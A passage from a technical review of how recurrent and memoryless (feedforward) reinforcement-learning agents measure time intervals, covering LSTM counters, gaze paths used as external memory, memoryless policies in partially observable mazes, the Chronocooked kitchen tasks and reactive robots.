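They also used a simplified version of Deverett and colleagues' reproduction task, with pulses instead of images and a tolerance of 20% of the interval. After 100,000 trials, the agents answered this share of trials correctly:

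| Sample interval (steps) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRNN | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

CogRNN clearly did better, but not reliably. Its results at 20 steps had a standard deviation of 0.5, which suggests some training runs succeeded and others failed completely. It also got only 20% of trials right at 15 steps, an interval it had not trained on.

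Kabir and colleagues' LSTM did poorly on the same ten intervals for which Deverett and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy. The two studies used different learning algorithms and rewards, and Deverett and colleagues, who used 200 actors, probably trained for much longer. Kabir and colleagues accept that their LSTM might have learned every interval with more training. The comparison is therefore evidence that LSTMs learn long intervals slowly, not that they can't learn them.

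Kabir and colleagues also looked at individual units in agents trained on the maze. The LSTM contained some units whose activity rose or fell steadily and others that were active only around a particular time. So even when a summary of an LSTM's activity shows a steady ramp, like the one Deverett and colleagues found, some of its units may encode time in other ways.

### How far the count can be trusted

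A counter is accurate only if its forget gate is very close to 1. With a gate of 0.999 and steps still 0.01 up and 0.01 down, the count after a 100-frame interval is 0.95 instead of 1.00. It keeps leaking on the way down and reaches zero after 91 frames, which is close enough to earn a reward even at the 12-frame tolerance. With a gate of 0.99, the count reaches only 0.63 and returns to zero after 49 frames. Either gate makes a 10-frame interval less than a frame too short, so a network trained only on short intervals may have a leak that hardly matters until the intervals get longer.

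Networks trained to count letters or brackets fail in this way. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings of up to 100 As and 100 Bs. It was correct up to about 256 of each, then began to accept strings with one B too many. They explain that its gates were not fully open, so the count might rise by 0.99 for each A and fall by 0.98 for each B. At those rates, the count takes about 101 Bs to return to zero after 100 As.

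El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained ten single-cell LSTMs to match opening and closing brackets in strings of up to 50. The networks were almost perfect on strings twice as long, but none got any string of 1,000 brackets right. On strings with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most failed shortly before the end because the count came down too fast. Longer training did not solve the problem.

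These failures come from training, since an LSTM can represent a much better counter. The best network in *Counting in Language with RNNs* trained on strings with at most 10 As and still worked on strings with more than 10,000. It had peephole connections, which let the gates read the cells directly instead of through the output gate. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002) used the same connections in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* to teach an LSTM to distinguish pulses 50 steps apart from pulses 49 steps apart.

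Weiss and colleagues conclude that vanilla RNNs and GRUs can count only up to some limit. A vanilla RNN applies tanh to its whole state at every step, which squashes the count. A GRU's activations also stay between −1 and 1, and its gates have to hold exact intermediate values for it to count at all. This limited counting range was enough for the intervals in Deverett and colleagues' task, although squashing may be why their vanilla RNN gave slightly biased answers.

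Long intervals are also harder to learn from. The longest trials in Deverett and colleagues' task did not fit into one training record, so backpropagation could not connect the answer to the Ready cue. Their agent may have avoided this by learning to count during shorter trials and then using the same counter for longer ones. An agent trained only on long intervals could not do this.

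## How can a controller without memory measure time?

A feedforward controller has no cell state to keep a count in, so it can use an earlier event only if that event still affects the current observation. The agent can often produce such an effect by moving in response to the event. Its current position, which it can observe, then depends on what it saw earlier.

### Remembering a turn by following a wall

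In the simplest case, an agent walks down a corridor to a T-junction, where a reward lies at the end of one arm. A sign at the entrance shows which arm, but the agent can't see it from the junction. An agent without memory can still choose correctly if it walks over to the left wall when the sign means left and to the right wall when it means right. It then follows whichever wall is beside it and turns to that side at the junction.

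Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents in a corridor like this, one with an LSTM and one without memory. The sign was a floor tile, grass for left and sand for right, and the agents could see only one tile around them. The memoryless agent reached the correct end in 99.0% of trials with grass and 97.7% with sand, and partway down the corridor it was nearly always on the matching side. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor, it reached the correct end in only 10.7% of trials with grass and 0.4% with sand, while the LSTM agent still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The memoryless agent's position was its only record of the sign, so after the push it had the wrong record.

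An agent's position can store more than one such choice. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, used a simulated maze with two signs in the first corridor, two successive junctions, and four destinations. They produced their wheeled robots' controllers by artificial evolution, repeatedly copying networks with random changes and keeping the ones that performed best. The best robot without memory reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing.

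This robot stored both signs in its position and orientation. If both were on the right, it drove down the right side of the first corridor, turned right, and came out on the right side of the next corridor, where it turned right again. If the first sign was on the right and the second on the left, it drove down the middle of the first corridor. It still turned right at the first junction, but it came out on the left side of the next corridor, so it turned left at the second junction. Carvalho and Nolfi could predict the robot's destination with 84% accuracy from its position and orientation 40 centimetres before the first junction.

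They suggest that evolution finds this strategy easily because a robot that drifts left shortly before a left turn does slightly better than one that doesn't. Over the generations the drift starts earlier, until it starts at the sign itself. The robot then doesn't need to remember the sign, because it begins to respond immediately.

When noise pushed the robot slightly off course, it usually steered back. Carvalho and Nolfi describe each route as a basin of attraction, a set of positions and orientations from which the robot's normal reactions all lead to the same destination. The robot fails when it enters the wrong basin. For example, in 46.7% of the trials with a left sign followed by a right one, it ended up at the destination for two left signs.

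Unlike a left-or-right choice, which has only two values and stays the same until the agent needs it, elapsed time has many values and changes on every frame. An agent that stores elapsed time in its position therefore has to keep moving.

### A loop that changes although the controller does not

Let x_t be the environment state, which includes the direction of the agent's gaze, and let o(x_t) be what the agent observes in that state. The policy π turns the observation into an action, and a rule g gives the next state. If the policy always chooses the same action for the same observation, then

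x_{t+1} = g(x_t, π(o(x_t)))

A recurrent controller would need another equation for its hidden state. Here only x carries over from one step to the next.

If F(x) is short for g(x, π(o(x))), the state after three steps is x_3 = F(F(F(x_0))). This has the same nested form as the hidden state of a recurrent network, so an event that changed the state at the first step can still affect the action at the fourth. The controller stores nothing and computes the same function π every time, but the combined state of the agent and its surroundings changes with time, and the controller receives a view of that state on every frame.

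This works as a clock only if the agent can see the part of the state that changes with time. The program that runs the interval task keeps a timer to determine when to flash the Set cue and whether to give a reward. The environment state therefore always includes the elapsed time, but the agent can't use it because the timer never appears on the screen.

The direction of the gaze, in contrast, is visible in every frame. When the gaze turns right, for example, the monitor moves left in the picture. The controller can therefore work out from a single frame where the agent is looking, even if the monitor shows nothing new.

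If p_t is the gaze's position and a_t the movement that the agent chooses, then

p_{t+1} = p_t + a_t

An LSTM cell with its forget gate at 1 follows the same equation. In the feedforward agent, the game program adds each movement to the gaze position, which stays fixed until the next movement, so the count doesn't decay. An agent that moves its gaze steadily in one direction can therefore read its gaze position as a counter.

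### A clock made of two rows

An invented example shows how such a counter can reproduce an interval. Suppose the agent's gaze moves over a grid with two long rows. The cross where each trial starts is at column 0 of the upper row, and the Go target is directly below it, at column 0 of the lower row. Each action moves the gaze by one unit, and the agent follows these rules:

| Where the gaze is | What is on the screen | Movement |
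|---|---|---|
| On the cross | No cue | None |
| On the cross | Ready | Right |
| Upper row, right of the cross | No cue | Right |
| Upper row, right of the cross | Set | Diagonally down and left |
| Lower row | Anything | Left |

This is a memoryless policy, because each rule depends only on what the agent can see now. If the sample interval is 30 frames, the trial goes like this:

| Frame | Cue | Row | Column |
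|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ready | Upper | 0 |
| 1 | | Upper | 1 |
| 15 | | Upper | 15 |
| 30 | Set | Upper | 30 |
| 31 | | Lower | 29 |
| 45 | | Lower | 15 |
| 60 | | Lower | 0 (target) |

The gaze reaches the target 30 frames after Set, which is the correct time. The gaze's position at frame 30 stored the number 30, which does not appear in the rules, and the gaze then took one frame per column to return. If Set comes after 70 frames, the gaze is at column 70 and takes 70 frames to return.

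The agent needs the lower row because the gaze's position has to record the phase of the trial as well as the time. At frames 15 and 45, the gaze is at column 15 and the monitor shows no cue. On a single row, these two moments would look identical, and the policy would have to output the same movement for both. If that movement were right, the gaze would never come back, and if it were left, the gaze would never get past column 15. The row records the phase, like the second cell in the LSTM counter, which stores the Set cue. The cross marks another phase, the wait before Ready.

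The Set cue appears only briefly, so the agent has to move its gaze to the lower row while the cue is visible. After that, the policy can ignore the cue.

During the wait, the gaze's position records only how much time is left. The gaze is at column 15 of the lower row both 15 frames after Set in a 30-frame trial and 45 frames after Set in a 60-frame trial. The agent can't tell these trials apart, but it doesn't have to, because both have 15 frames left.

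### The paths of the trained agent

Deverett and colleagues also plotted the feedforward agent's gaze paths, again averaged over rewarded trials with the same sample interval. After the Ready cue, the gaze follows much the same path from trial to trial. When the Set cue appears, the gaze leaves this path and follows another to the target. The longer the sample interval, the further the gaze travels before it leaves the first path, and the larger the whole movement is.

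These paths have the same basic design as the two rows. The distance along the path after Ready records the elapsed time, and a separate path to the target distinguishes the wait from the measurement.

The real paths can't be as simple as the rows, because the Go target is not directly below the cross at a convenient distance. Wherever the gaze turns off, the rest of its path to the target has to take about as long as the path so far, so it has to reach the target faster after a short sample interval than after a long one. A memoryless policy can do this by making the speed and direction of the gaze depend on its current position.

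The recurrent agent answers 10-frame samples accurately even though its gaze starts near the cross, so the gaze can reach the target in about ten frames. Gaze speed therefore cannot explain why the feedforward agent tends to wait too long after the shortest samples.

Déletang and colleagues pushed their agent across the corridor, but Deverett and colleagues did not run a similar test by pushing the gaze off its path. Still, the gaze is the obvious place for information about the elapsed time, because the controller has no internal memory and the monitor looks the same throughout the sample interval. The averaged gaze paths also leave out unrewarded trials and smooth over the variation between rewarded ones, so the gaze on a single trial may wander much more than the averages show.

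The agent's hidden units also respond differently to different intervals, though less clearly than the LSTM's cells. The units respond to the picture, which changes with the gaze, and the gaze changes with time. Their responses therefore don't show that the network stores the time.

### Stigmergy and autostigmergy

Deverett and colleagues call the feedforward agent's strategy "autostigmergy", because the agent's own effects on its surroundings serve as an external memory that guides its later actions. They adapted the word from "stigmergy", a term used in the study of social insects. They also compare the agent to rats that learned to time an interval by performing a routine of movements.

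According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959, from the Greek words for "sting" and "work". He wanted to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest together although each seems to work alone. He proposed that they coordinate through the nest itself. A particular arrangement of building material prompts a termite to add to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next step. For example, termites build pillars from soil pellets that carry a chemical attractant, so they add more pellets to larger piles.

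The next step may come from another termite or the same one. If the same animal always takes the next step, the process is close to autostigmergy. Theraulaz and Bonabeau give the example of a solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor*, which builds a curved mud funnel over the entrance to its nest. The wasp builds in five stages, and the result of each stage is the stimulus for the next. In a 1978 experiment, Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance, which normally prompts a wasp to start building. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first.

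A memoryless policy would make the same mistake. The wasp may well have other kinds of memory, but here the state of the funnel determined what it did.

However, the wasp's funnel is a separate object that remains when the wasp flies away, whereas the direction of an agent's gaze is part of its own posture. The agent leaves no mark on the monitor or anything else. Carvalho and Nolfi describe their robots as storing information in the relation between the agent and its environment, which fits this case better. Autostigmergy covers both cases, because the agent's body is part of the environment state.

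### Why this clock is imprecise

The two-row clock never makes a mistake, but the trained feedforward agent's answers vary widely and it copes less well with new intervals. Deverett and colleagues did not establish why. The calculations below show how random steps and imperfect vision would both have these effects in the invented example, but they are not results from the experiment.

The agent draws each movement from a probability distribution, and the training method includes a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Suppose, then, that the gaze in the two-row example does not move exactly one unit per frame, but either moves two units or stays still, with equal probability. It still covers one unit per frame on average. After n frames, however, its position has a standard deviation of √n units, which is 5.5 units after 30 frames. The journey back adds as much variation again, so the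 standard deviation of the whole answer is √(2n) frames:

| Sample interval (frames) | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the answer (frames) | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |

The trained agent's answers vary more than this, with a spread of about 16 frames for the shortest interval and 22 for the longest. The spread also grows less than it would from random steps alone, which would make it three times as large at 100 frames as at 10. Adding an error with a standard deviation of 15 frames at every interval would bring the calculated values to 15.7 and 20.6 frames, close to the observed ones. Such an error could arise if the gaze were not always in the same place when Ready flashed. But the only evidence for the figure of 15 frames is that it makes the calculated values fit.

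A reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' paper pointed out that a spread that grows with the square root of the interval is a sign of counting, while in animals the spread typically grows in direct proportion to the interval. Deverett and colleagues fitted the spread with the formula a + bx^c, where x is the interval, and found that c was 0.7, between the 0.5 of a pure square root and the 1 of a straight line. Random steps combined with a constant error also give a curve slightly less steep than a straight line, so the fit does not rule out that combination.

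The agent cannot correct these errors as the robots in the maze could. Every position near the left wall meant the same thing, so a robot could drift a little and steer back without losing information. The agent can likewise steer its gaze back if it drifts off the upper row. But if the gaze drifts forward along the row, from column 30 to column 35, it looks as if five more frames had passed. A recurrent agent avoids this problem while it measures the sample, because its count does not depend on random movements. During the wait, it can also compare the count with the position of its gaze and adjust its speed.

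Random steps would also explain why the agent doesn't wait long enough after the longest samples. With the coin-toss steps and the ten training intervals, the average sample that brings the gaze to column 100 lasts only about 95 frames, so the agent will make smaller errors on average if it moves back from there slightly faster. For the same reason, it would wait too long after the shortest samples.

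Imperfect vision can add further errors. Leibo and colleagues tested the eyesight of another agent, UNREAL, and found that it was worse at recognising small shapes than a person who saw the same low-resolution pictures (84 by 84 pixels). They suggest that UNREAL's network may lose detail as it shrinks the picture from layer to layer. The network in the timing agents also shrinks the picture several times, so it may blur small differences in where the agent is looking.

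In the two-row example, the agent has to recognise the row, but not the exact column. Suppose it mistakes one row for the other on one frame in ten, and so moves the gaze the wrong way. The gaze then advances only 0.8 units per frame on average, reaching about column 24 after 30 frames. It is just as slow on the way back, so the return takes 24/0.8 = 30 frames. The average answer is still correct, but its standard deviation is now about 6 frames, even if nothing else varies in the steps. Rows with a wider gap between them would be easier to distinguish, but the gaze would take longer to cross the gap.

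The invented rules work for any interval because the movement is the same in every column. A network, however, has to learn how to move from the pictures it is trained on. New intervals within the trained range should be easy to handle, since random steps scatter the gaze between the usual turning points. For instance, a 45-frame sample brings the gaze to a place it sometimes reaches after 40 or 50 frames. But after 100 frames without a Set cue, the gaze moves into places where the network has rarely or never had to respond to one. If the gaze stops at the end of its usual path, every longer sample will lead to the same wait. If the gaze continues, the network has to steer it back from an unfamiliar view.

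The path also needs enough room. In *Chronocooked*, the recent set of timing tasks in a simulated kitchen, the agent moves around a grid of at most 15 squares, some of them counters it can't cross. The agent without a recurrent network showed only limited ability to time intervals there, perhaps partly because it had so few places to go.

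## What does a feedforward agent need, and when does it fail?

A feedforward agent can time an interval only if its actions change what it sees. Its path also has to be long enough, and any two moments that call for different actions have to look different. Training has to find such a path, and it may fail to even when one exists. In the small simulated kitchen of *Chronocooked*, feedforward agents mostly failed to distinguish durations that recurrent agents distinguished almost every time.

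### Holding the gaze still

A reviewer asked Deverett and colleagues to make their agents keep their gaze inside a small box around the cross until the Set cue, and predicted that the feedforward agent would then become almost completely unable to do the task.

The reasoning is sound because, if the box is small enough, the picture hardly changes between Ready and Set, so nothing in view when Set flashes depends on the length of the sample interval. The agent couldn't measure that interval, but it could still produce a duration, since its gaze is free after Set. Always taking the same slow path to the target could earn it some reward.

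If the agent also had to keep its gaze still after Set, until a single jump to the target, it could only leave at random, like the earlier agent that had to press a button in front of a blank screen. Suppose the correct wait is 50 frames and the agent leaves with a probability of 1/50 on each frame. It is less than 8 frames off if it leaves somewhere between frame 43 and frame 57, and the chance of that is

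0.98^42 − 0.98^57 ≈ 0.43 − 0.32 = 0.11

No other constant probability does better. The task used tolerances of 12 and 20 frames. At 12 frames, random leaving succeeds about 17% of the time, while the trained feedforward agent succeeds a little less than half the time by the earlier estimate. At 20 frames, that estimate gives the trained agent a success rate of about two-thirds, compared with about 30% for random leaving. So moving the gaze more than doubles the agent's success rate, even though the agent still times the interval poorly.

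The researchers tried the reviewer's control, but the result was inconclusive. When they required fixation during training, every agent failed to learn, including the recurrent ones. An untrained agent moves its gaze at random, so it rarely stays still long enough to finish a trial and discover the reward. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of leaving the box on each frame stays inside for 10 frames about a third of the time, but for 100 frames only about once in 38,000 attempts.

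The researchers also trained agents in the usual way and required fixation only afterwards. These agents did not keep their gaze in place either. This is a little surprising for the recurrent agent, because its average gaze stays near the cross until Set, but its gaze could still wander a good deal on single trials.

A test that both agents fail can't show which of them depends on moving. The researchers concluded that agents would need careful training to learn fixation, much as animals do. It would be simpler for the program to ignore the agent's movements until Set, so that no agent has to learn to keep still. The feedforward agent would then certainly fail to measure the sample. The experiment would be worth running for the recurrent agent, which might rely on small movements that don't show up in the averages.

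### A path that does not come back on itself

Moving is not enough if it soon brings the agent back to a place it has already been. Suppose the environment is deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), the agent always responds to the same observation with the same action, and the observation shows everything the agent's movements can change. If an observation then repeats, the agent takes the same action as before, sees the same next observation, and loops until something else in the scene changes.

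The shortest loop is a single step. If the agent responds to a picture by staying where it is, it gets the same picture again and stays there indefinitely. On a longer loop, the agent's position tracks elapsed time, but only within one lap. An agent that circles a room of eight squares, one square per step, is on the same square after 4, 12 and 20 steps, so it can't tell these durations apart.

This limits how long an agent can time with a given number of positions, but two positions have to look different only if they require different movements. In the two-row clock of the previous section, for example, the agent has to recognise the row but not the column.

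Randomness can stretch a short path. Suppose an agent has to wait 50 frames and has a row of k squares to cross. On each frame it moves to the next square with probability k/50 and otherwise stays put. It takes 50 frames on average to get past the last square, however many there are, but the standard deviation of that time is √(k(1 − k/50)) / (k/50):

| Squares in the row | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
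|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (frames) | 49.5 | 21.2 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 0 |

With one square, this agent leaves at random, and with 50 it times the interval perfectly. Each extra square makes the wait more regular. A feedforward agent with only a few squares can therefore get the average wait right, but its individual waits will vary a lot.

### How much do memoryless policies lose?

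Timing in front of a still screen is an extreme case of a general problem that researchers studied in the 1990s using mazes in which several places look alike. In Singh and colleagues' two-state example, a memoryless agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. They also proved that there may be no memoryless policy that is best for every observation at once. Changing the agent's move in one place can improve results from some starting points and worsen them from others, so it isn't always obvious what "best" should mean.

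In some mazes, though, the loss can be small. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) describes a maze that Michael Littman studied in 1994, a 9 by 6 grid with obstacles. The agent sees only the eight squares around it, and the 46 possible starting squares give only 30 different views. The best memoryless policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all the starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knows exactly where it is. Most of the squares that look alike happen to need the same move, or nearly the same.

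Memoryless policies did much worse in a smaller maze. It has 11 squares, and the agent sees only whether there is a wall to its left or right, unless it has reached the goal or a penalty square. With six observations and four moves, there are 4,096 deterministic memoryless policies, and Loch and Singh evaluated all of them. The best earned 0.024 per step, while a policy with memory earned 0.11. Three of the squares look alike, and one of them is next to the penalty. The safest move for all three is north, so the agent keeps bumping into a wall in the corner and escapes only when the maze's random noise makes it slip sideways. When Loch and Singh let the agent see its previous and current observations, the best policy earned 0.112.

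*My Brain is Full* (2013), a study of policies with a small, fixed amount of memory, also found that such policies often do much better than the best memoryless one. It describes the search for the best policy as hard, with or without memory. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind. The maze with 30 views allows 4^30 deterministic policies, or about 10^18. There are also policies that choose at random, though *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that the best memoryless policy never needs more than a limited amount of randomness.

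These results describe the worst case. Loch and Singh's learning agent found the 416-step policy by ordinary trial and error. In a larger simulated office with 89 states, their memoryless agent reached the goal within 251 steps on 77% of trials, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method, which used memory. A policy with memory could in principle do at least as well as theirs, but the earlier methods had not found one that did.

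The number of look-alike places therefore matters less than whether they need different moves. When an agent waits in front of a still screen, every frame looks the same, but exactly one needs a different action. This is about the worst case for a memoryless policy, unless the agent can make the frames look different.

### Training on ten steps at a time

An agent may not discover a good path even when one exists. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Deverett and colleagues split each 100-frame training record into ten 10-frame chunks and computed the updates to the policy and the baseline from each chunk separately. This severely impaired the feedforward agent but not the recurrent one.

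The learning rule helps to explain why. For each step s, the learner computes a target for the baseline V. If the records come from the current policy, the formula in the paper's appendix simplifies to

r_s + γr_{s+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{s+n−1} + γ^n V(x_{s+n})

where n is the number of steps left in the record or chunk. The learner adds up the rewards that the agent actually received over those n steps and relies on the baseline for everything after that. The same calculation also drives the changes to the policy.

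Even the shortest correct trial, with a sample interval of 10 frames, takes 20 frames from Ready to the answer, so no 10-frame chunk can contain all of it. An early movement therefore gets credit for the final reward only if the baseline's estimate, at most ten frames later, is already higher for trials that are going well than for the others.

The recurrent agent's baseline can do this because it receives the LSTM's output, which may include a count. The feedforward agent's baseline receives only the current picture. Early in training, when the gaze wanders irregularly, the same picture may appear 10 frames after Ready on one trial and 80 frames after it on another, so the baseline can only learn the average reward that follows that picture. Once the agent has a regular path, the picture shows the time and the baseline becomes useful, but the agent needs useful credit to develop that path.

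A 100-frame record can contain a whole correct trial if the sample interval is shorter than about 50 frames, so a sequence of movements that happens to end at the right moment gets credit directly from the reward. The recurrent agent has a further advantage because the chunks affected only the reinforcement learning part of the calculation. Backpropagation through time still covered all 100 frames, so an error near the answer could change how the network had responded to the Ready cue. Deverett and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered most.

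Singh and colleagues had described the underlying problem 25 years earlier with a small example. Two starting places lead to places that look the same, with no reward on the way. A reward of 2 reliably follows a step later from one start but not the other. A method that uses only the next step gives both starts the same value because both lead to the same observation, whereas averaging the total reward over whole episodes gives them different values.

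How far ahead does the learner have to look? Loch, in *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, investigated this with the mazes above and a task in which a shuttle carries supplies between two space stations. His agents used eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent observations and actions. When a reward arrives, the learner gives each recorded action a share of the credit. Loch cut these records off after one step or a few:

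| Task | Credit for one step | Credit for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with 30 views | Reached the goal only from nearby starts | Best memoryless policy |
| Shuttle | Did not reach the goal | Best memoryless policy |
| Office | Reached the goal on 51% of trials | 77% of trials, the best known |
| Maze with 11 squares | Best memoryless policy | Best memoryless policy |

Loch expected the necessary length to depend on the task, particularly on the delay between an important decision and its reward. He tried to construct tasks that needed more than two steps but found none. The interval task looks like one, since ten steps were not enough. But Deverett and colleagues used a neural network and a different learning method, so their result does not directly contradict his.

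These agents still count as memoryless even though an eligibility trace is a memory of the present episode, because only the learning algorithm uses the trace. It helps to adjust the policy, but the policy never receives it as an input. After training, the agent performs just as well without the trace.

Changing the layout can also prevent an agent from learning. Another reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' work observed that the feedforward agent's path depends on where things are on the monitor, so moving them would make the path useless. The researchers tried placing the target at random, and their agents failed to learn. A suitable memoryless policy might still exist if the agent can tell where the target is, but the agent would have to learn a different return path for each target position, which is far more to learn. The recurrent agents failed too, which suggests that lack of memory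 was not the only difficulty.

### A kitchen with a hidden timer

*Chronocooked* provides a second comparison of feedforward and recurrent agents, in a deliberately simple kitchen. As in the Overcooked kitchen described earlier, the agent puts an onion in an oven and later delivers the soup. It can move one square at a time, wait, or interact with a counter next to it. It sees the layout, its position, what it is carrying and whether the oven is on, but not the oven's timer. An episode ends when the agent delivers the soup or after 200 steps.

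The feedforward agent has a small image-processing network and no recurrent layer. The recurrent agents add either an LSTM or a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), whose units change gradually, somewhat as biological neurons do. Both types came with 8, 125 or 256 units. The researchers trained every agent four times on each version of a task.

In the simplest task, the soup is ready after a fixed number of steps, and nothing shows when. The researchers recorded the first oven check, the moment when the agent begins the unbroken series of attempts that ends with the soup coming out. The averages for the feedforward agent and the largest LSTM were:

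| Cooking time (steps) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LSTM, 256 units | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 23.7 |

Early attempts again had no penalty, and the feedforward agent started trying the oven almost at once and kept trying until it worked. This strategy suits a memoryless policy because a failed attempt leaves the picture unchanged, so the agent naturally tries again. If it waited instead, it would be just as likely to keep waiting, perhaps until the episode ended. The table therefore shows that the feedforward agent did not time the oven, but it does not show that the agent couldn't have.

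A harder task removes this option. The agent can take the soup out at any moment, but gets less reward or none if it does so too early or too late. In the more forgiving version, the window for each cooking time begins just after the next shorter cooking time. For example, with cooking times of 2 and 4 steps, the agent has to take the soup out by step 2 for the shorter time and at step 3 or 4 for the longer one. The oven's appearance shows which cooking time applies. Training starts with the shortest time and adds longer ones as the agent improves.

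In the forgiving version, the feedforward agent managed only the shortest cooking time. This is very weak evidence of timing, because the window for that time starts at zero, so an almost immediate check counts. The published results conflict on the exact version, in which the agent has to check at a single step. According to the main text, one training run of the feedforward agent succeeded, but according to Appendix A, none got past a preliminary stage that resembles the simplest task. The large LSTMs learned the exact version with at least one cooking time, but all the CTRNNs failed it, so recurrence alone was not enough.

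In the temporal bisection task, the oven runs for either a short or a long time and then shows that it is ready. The agent has to take the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. Trying the oven early doesn't help, and the agent may take as long as it likes over the delivery. The researchers used many pairs of times, from easy ones such as 2 and 24 steps to hard ones such as 6 and 8. They counted a training run as successful if the agent's choices shifted from the short counter to the long one as the cooking time increased:

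| Agent | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of those, runs that learned bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

These are percentages of training runs, not of trials. An agent that takes every soup to the same counter is right on half of the trials, but its run counts as a failure. The feedforward agent learned the distinction in about one run in twelve. The smallest recurrent agents had the opposite problem. Most never learned to deliver soup, but all those that did also learned to judge the time.

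### Does temporal-difference learning supply the time?

*Chronocooked* explains the feedforward agent's occasional success, and the earlier success of Deverett and colleagues' agent, by the way such agents learn. Temporal-difference learning improves an estimate of future reward by comparing it with the estimate one step later:

V(x_t) ← V(x_t) + α(r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t))

where α sets the size of the correction. According to *Chronocooked*, this can give an agent information about time without any explicit memory, although the bisection results suggest that it isn't enough by itself.

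A feedforward agent's weights can come to encode how many steps usually separate each view from the reward. In the two-row clock, a reward of 1 at the target gives column 15 of the lower row a value of about 0.99^15, or 0.86, and column 60 a value of 0.55. Deverett and colleagues mention assigning credit to past actions as one of two ways a recurrent agent could store timing information, and note that a feedforward agent still has this one available.

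But temporal-difference learning can't track how much time has passed in the present trial, because it works by changing the weights, and a trained agent's weights stay the same throughout a trial. The agent can use its learned values to infer the time from its view only if the view changes as time passes. That is why Deverett and colleagues refer to the path of their trained feedforward agent's gaze when they explain how it measured the interval.

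The explanation also can't account for the difference between the two studies, because the feedforward agents in the kitchen learned from temporal-difference errors too. Their poorer results more likely come from the task, the space, or the training.

A feedforward agent can in principle solve the bisection task by following a route through the kitchen. Suppose it can reach the oven from two squares, A and B. It puts in the onion from A, then walks slowly to B and stays there. If the oven is ready early, the agent is still near A and collects the soup from A; if the oven is ready late, it collects the soup from B. It then only has to take soup from A to the short counter and soup from B to the long one. With this route, the agent's choice would switch abruptly at a certain duration. Choices did switch abruptly in the few successful feedforward runs, whereas the recurrent agents' choices changed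 gradually.

The plan fails if the agent can reach the oven from only one square. On every trial, the agent then stands on that square holding the soup, sees the same thing, and chooses between the counters with the same probabilities, no matter how long the oven was on. Its earlier position can't help, because it had to leave that position to fetch the soup. In the interval task, the agent never has to give up its record of the elapsed time, because its gaze moves directly from its position at Set to the target.

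Even when a route exists, the agent may have trouble learning it. An agent that takes all its soup to one counter does no better than chance until it both walks from A to B as time passes and chooses the counter based on where it collected the soup. It has to learn both habits together because neither brings extra reward alone. In the interval task, by contrast, a small change in the gaze's path directly changes when the gaze reaches the target, so the agent can improve gradually.

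The kitchen agents also had less opportunity to find a solution by chance. They trained on the bisection task for 960,000 steps, whereas Deverett and colleagues' last 60,000 trials alone probably took more than six million frames, since a correct trial lasts 110 frames on average. Deverett and colleagues also gave their agent a small bonus for varying its choices, which the kitchen agents didn't get. Training the feedforward agents for longer, with the bonus, would show whether they just needed more time to find a route, and a kitchen with more floor space and several ways to reach the oven would show whether they needed more room.

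## How much memory can the surroundings replace?

Roboticists were studying agents without internal memory well before Deverett and colleagues trained theirs. Their robots could often manage without a record of the past because they could still sense whatever they needed to know. When that information can no longer be sensed, an agent needs a trace of it. Some researchers have given agents a place to write such traces. In 2026, Martin and colleagues tried to measure how much an agent gains from traces that are simply part of the scene.

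### Robots that can look again

An agent that can move has some control over what it senses next. *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) describes four ways a robot without internal state can benefit from this. It can avoid places that look alike but need different actions, and it can seek out positions from which the things it has to tell apart look less alike. If it behaves regularly, what it senses can also reveal something indirectly. In Déletang and colleagues' corridor, for example, the agent's position beside the left wall indicated that it had passed a left sign. Finally, a long series of simple reactions can produce a useful behaviour that no single reaction produces.

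An experiment with a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, shows how reactions combine. In *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, Nolfi describes a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres with a cylinder in a random place. The robot has to find the cylinder and stay near it. His *Evolving Emergent Behaviours* explains that a feedforward network connects the robot's eight infrared sensors, which respond to nearby objects, directly to the motors of its two wheels. Nolfi evolved the weights by keeping the networks whose robots spent the most time near the cylinder.

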